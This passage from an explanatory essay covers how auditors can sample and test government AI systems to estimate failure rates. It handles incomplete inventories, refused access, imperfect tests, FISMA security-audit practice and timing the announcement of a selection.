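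Tests of government AI have produced nothing like that volume of results, and failed tests on different systems are harder to compare than amounts of unpaid tax. Still, a tester who returns each year should keep the results from chosen and randomly drawn systems in one file and record how each system was selected. She can then use all the results to decide where to look next, and only the properly weighted ones to estimate a failure rate.

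### Systems that no draw can reach

Weights correct for unequal chances, but they can't do anything for a system with no chance. The resulting error is simple to work out. Let u be the share of systems missing from the list, L the failure rate among listed systems and M the rate among missing ones. Then:

true rate = (1 − u) × L + u × M

The tester measures only L. If she subtracts it from the true rate, what remains is:

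error = u × (M − L)

Systems missing from the list cause an error in the estimated failure rate equal to their share of all systems times the difference between their failure rate and that of the listed systems. This error is zero if the list is complete or if both groups fail at the same rate, and running more tests does not reduce it.

ICE provides a realistic figure for u, since its public inventory in 2024 may have missed 19 of 42 tools, or 45 percent. Nobody has measured how often the tools fail. If 20 percent of the listed tools had a serious fault and 50 percent of the missing ones did, the true rate would be:

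23/42 × 20% + 19/42 × 50% = 34 percent

A tester who examined every listed tool would report 20 percent and be 14 points too low.

The 50 percent figure is a guess. If she has no basis for a guess, she can still work out the two extremes. The true rate is 11 percent if none of the missing tools is faulty and 56 percent if all of them are. The gap always equals the missing share, here 45 points.

Even a range this wide is often enough to settle an argument. Suppose a legislator wants to act if more than 30 percent of ICE's tools are faulty. The true rate passes 30 percent only if more than about 42 percent of the missing tools are faulty, which is twice the rate among the listed ones. People can then argue about whether that is plausible, given what they know about why the tools were missing.

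Official statisticians set much higher standards for their lists. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a US federal agency, expects its staff to aim for coverage above 95 percent in the lists they use to draw survey samples, both overall and within each major group. Staff must improve a list if there is no evidence that it covers at least 85 percent. The bounds are five points apart at 95 percent coverage and 15 points apart at 85 percent. ICE's 2024 list covered about 55 percent, well below both thresholds.

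The requirement for each major group also matters for AI, because an inventory could cover 90 percent of a government's systems, including every meeting scheduler, and still omit half the investigative tools.

### When access is refused

A system that the tester draws but cannot test creates the same problem as one missing from the list, and she can treat it the same way. Suppose that suppliers refuse access to six of the 30 high-impact uses, and eight of the other 24 fail. The failure rate among tested systems is 33 percent, but the rate in the whole sample could be anywhere from 27 percent (8 ÷ 30), if all six untested systems are sound, to 47 percent (14 ÷ 30), if all six are faulty.

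The tester should keep the six in the count and, if the law allows, name the parties that refused. Replacing the six with systems whose agencies and suppliers agree to tests would bring the total back to 30 and narrow the reported margin of error, but the results would still not cover systems whose agencies or suppliers refuse. Worse, the final figures would show 30 tests and no sign of any refusal.

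Refusals add to the uncertainty caused by gaps in the list. If a tester could examine only 80 percent of ICE's listed tools, she would reach 44 percent of all 42. If 20 percent of the tools she tested failed, the bounds on the failure rate for all 42 would widen from 11–56 percent to 9–65 percent.

The tester can identify refused systems, unlike missing entries, and compare them with the tested ones by agency, supplier and purpose. If five of the six refused systems were policing tools, she would have good reason not to assume that they fail at the average rate.

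### Flaws that a test misses

So far each test has been treated as if it always gave the right answer. In practice tests miss some faults, especially when the tester has only black-box access. If tests catch a share s of the faulty systems, and never fail a sound one, the correction is:

true rate = measured rate ÷ s

If tests catch only 80 percent of faulty systems, the estimated failure rate rises from 40 to 50 percent among high-impact uses and from 13.7 to about 17 percent overall. If tests catch only 70 percent, 30 passes with no failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as nearly 14 percent, instead of 9.5 percent.

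Estimating s is difficult. One way is to plant known faults in copies of some systems, without telling the testers which, and count how many they find. If they find 14 of 20, s is about 70 percent, but with only 20 planted faults the plausible range is 46 to 88 percent. The corrected rate for high-impact uses could then be anywhere from 45 to 87 percent, before allowing for chance in which systems were drawn. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them in order to plant them.

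Tests can err in the other direction too. A reporter might misread a tax rule and mark a correct answer wrong. When most systems are sound, even a few such false alarms matter. If tests wrongly fail a share f of sound systems, the formula becomes:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose testing catches 80 percent of faulty systems (s) and 13.7 percent of the systems tested fail. The true share of faulty systems is then 15 percent if 2 percent of sound systems wrongly fail (f), but only about 5 percent if 10 percent do. Repeating each failed test and letting the agency check the facts should keep f low.

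The teams also need to agree on one definition of failure before they draw the sample, and to put roughly equal effort into testing each system. If they spend a week on each fraud-scoring system and an hour on each chatbot, part of the difference in failure rates will come from the difference in testing time.

### How information-security auditors choose systems

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires each US agency to have an independent security evaluation every year. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual independent evaluation* section, this must include tests on "a representative subset of the agency's information systems". The agency's office of inspector general (OIG) does the work or, often, hires an accounting firm. Federal AI rules contain no comparable requirement, so these evaluations are the closest working model for a programme of AI tests.

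The law does not define "representative", and recent audits have chosen by judgement:

| Systems belonging to | In the inventory | Tested | How the auditors chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education Department | 184 | 5 | From 60 that remained after applying risk and variety criteria |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | 47 | 4 | The main network, plus three systems not tested in earlier years |
| That agency's inspector general | 23 | 2 | The main network, plus a cloud system not tested before |

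Education Department OIG's *U.S. Department of Education's Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Report* (2025) gives detailed criteria for the first choice. They favoured systems that were new, valuable or mission-critical, or that held personal data, and called for a mix of offices and of cloud and other systems. They excluded the inspector general's own systems. FHFA OIG's *Audit of the Federal Housing Finance Agency's Information Security Programs and Practices* (2026) records that the housing agency's auditors did test its inspector general's systems, and including them seems the better practice.

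At the Small Business Administration, auditors picked seven systems and aimed for a similar mix, according to SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act Evaluation Report* (2026). They excluded systems covered by the previous five evaluations, except financial ones. Four of the seven had unresolved vulnerabilities or settings that broke the rules. That 57 percent rate can't be applied to all of the agency's systems, because the auditors deliberately included valuable systems and left out many that had recently been audited and perhaps repaired.

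When so few systems can be tested, choosing them by judgement is defensible for the same reason as in the case of the tester with five. Five systems drawn at random from the department's 184 might easily have missed the ones that control who can log in to its network. But results from systems chosen this way support only limited conclusions about the rest. In their covering letter, the Education auditors call security effective "for the subset of information systems evaluated", while in the summary that follows they call the department's overall programme effective. They also reviewed department-wide policies, so the broader verdict rests on more than the five systems, but nobody can calculate a margin of error for the other 179.

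The same firm sampled more carefully when it chose items to check within the systems. Its guide suggests checking 23 to 25 items in a population of 53 to 249, and notes that for larger populations, size has "virtually no effect" on the number needed. For 101 exemptions from the rule that staff log in with an identity card, the auditors raised the sample to 48 because of past problems. The guide would have called for testing 23 to 25 of the 184 systems if it had been applied to them, but it is meant for checking controls, and a system takes far longer to test than an exemption form.

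Security ratings also grade an agency's practices rather than how often its systems fail. Under CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), auditors score those practices from 1 to 5, and 4 normally counts as effective. They may take staged break-ins into account, but much of the score depends on whether the agency has policies, follows them and measures the results. If an AI programme copied this scale, an agency could score well by keeping good paperwork about a harmful system. The programme would do better to copy the yearly duty and the access that comes with it, and to report how many systems failed a test.

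### Checking whether the list is complete

Security auditors also have to judge whether the inventory they sample from is complete, because a fair test of a subset depends on it. OMB's 2005 report to Congress on FISMA described an inventory of major systems, including national security systems, that agencies had to use for testing their controls.

In CIGIE's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Metrics Evaluator's Guide* (2025), the inspectors general's joint council recommends comparing the inventory with lists that the agency did not compile for the purpose:

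- data from the federal cybersecurity agency on which of the agency's systems are reachable from the internet
- a list of the agency's websites outside the .gov domain, kept by the General Services Administration
- website scans by third parties
- agreements that govern connections between one system and another
- records of changes to systems, and correspondence about cloud services.

This method uses the same idea as estimating missing AI systems from two lists, but auditors following the guide look for mismatches rather than estimate a total. It works best for systems with a web address. A scan would find a public chatbot but not a scoring model inside a benefits database. Agreements between systems look more promising for finding AI, because a fraud-scoring model needs a source of claimant data, which an agreement may record.

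The EPA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency lacked a complete and accurate system inventory in 2024. ExecutiveGov reported that KPMG auditors found the Energy Department did not have a comprehensive inventory fully in place. The EPA still received an overall grade of 4, because the inventory is one question among many. A tester who wants a failure rate can't treat inventory coverage as one item in an average, because it determines how far every other result applies.

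AI testers with audit powers could draw 30 systems from the security inventory instead of drawing offices at random. They could then look inside each system for AI that the AI inventory misses. The security inventory has gaps too, so any estimate would still be a minimum.

### Adding systems found off the list

A tester will sometimes learn of an unlisted system from a contract or a news report. She should test it if she can. The safest way to count it is to treat it like a system she chose outright, which counts once and represents only itself.

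Suppose she discovers five of ICE's 19 missing tools, tests all five, and finds three faulty. With a 20 percent failure rate among the 23 listed tools, the lower bound on the failure rate for all 42 tools rises from 11 to 18 percent, and the upper bound falls from 56 to 51 percent. The bounds are now 33 points apart, which is the share of tools still unknown (14 of 42).

She should not assume that the remaining 14 also fail 60 percent of the time. The five that became public may be worse than the rest, because reporters and litigants look for harmful tools, or they may be better, if the agency hid its most troublesome tools more carefully.

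If the tester finds many unlisted systems, she can add them to the list before the draw so that they too have a known chance of selection. Chumney notes in *Errors and Sampling Frames* (2012) that merging lists improves coverage but can bring in entries that don't belong. With lists of AI systems, the most likely problem is duplicates. A system that appears twice has roughly twice the chance of selection, so the tester must either remove the duplicate or halve the system's weight.

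The tester should not replace a system she has already drawn with a newly discovered one, even if the new one looks much more interesting. The drawn system stands for dozens or hundreds of others, and if she dropped it, the sample would no longer represent the list.

### Announcing the selection

Security auditors notify agencies before an audit begins. On 15 April 2026, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General sent the department's chief information officer a memo, *Fiscal Year 2026 FISMA Compliance Evaluation*, saying that work would begin immediately and that an opening meeting would follow. GAO gave no such notice before submitting its covert applications to the health marketplace, because a warning would have defeated their purpose.

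Advance notice of a test gives an agency time to fix faults, which is welcome if the fixes last. But the agency could also add a temporary filter to a chatbot, return a system to pilot status, or relabel it. The tester would then measure how the system behaves when its owners expect a test. She can avoid this with a public chatbot by not announcing the test. To test a fraud-scoring system, however, she needs staff to set up a copy and provide data, so they will know which system she has chosen.

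Predictable selection has a similar effect without any announcement. Under the Small Business Administration's approach, the owner of a non-financial system that has just been evaluated can expect not to be evaluated again for several years. Strict rotation eventually reaches every system, but with small samples it takes a long time. At five systems a year, the Education Department's auditors would need about 37 years to get through 184.

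If a new sample is drawn each year, any system can be chosen in any year. With a yearly chance of 6.7 percent, a high-impact use has about a 29 percent chance of being tested at least once in five years. That may be too low to worry anyone, but a system that has been tested can still be chosen again.

The tester can announce her method in advance but keep the selection secret until shortly before the test. She first saves a dated copy of the inventory, so that later changes to an agency's labels don't affect the draw. She then publishes the groups the systems are sorted into, their chances of selection, and the definition of failure. She draws the systems on a preannounced date, using numbers that nobody could have predicted or chosen, such as public lottery results. She then notifies each selected agency and asks it to preserve the version in use that day, along with its settings and logs.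 If the agency improves the system before the test, she can run the same cases on both versions and report the difference.
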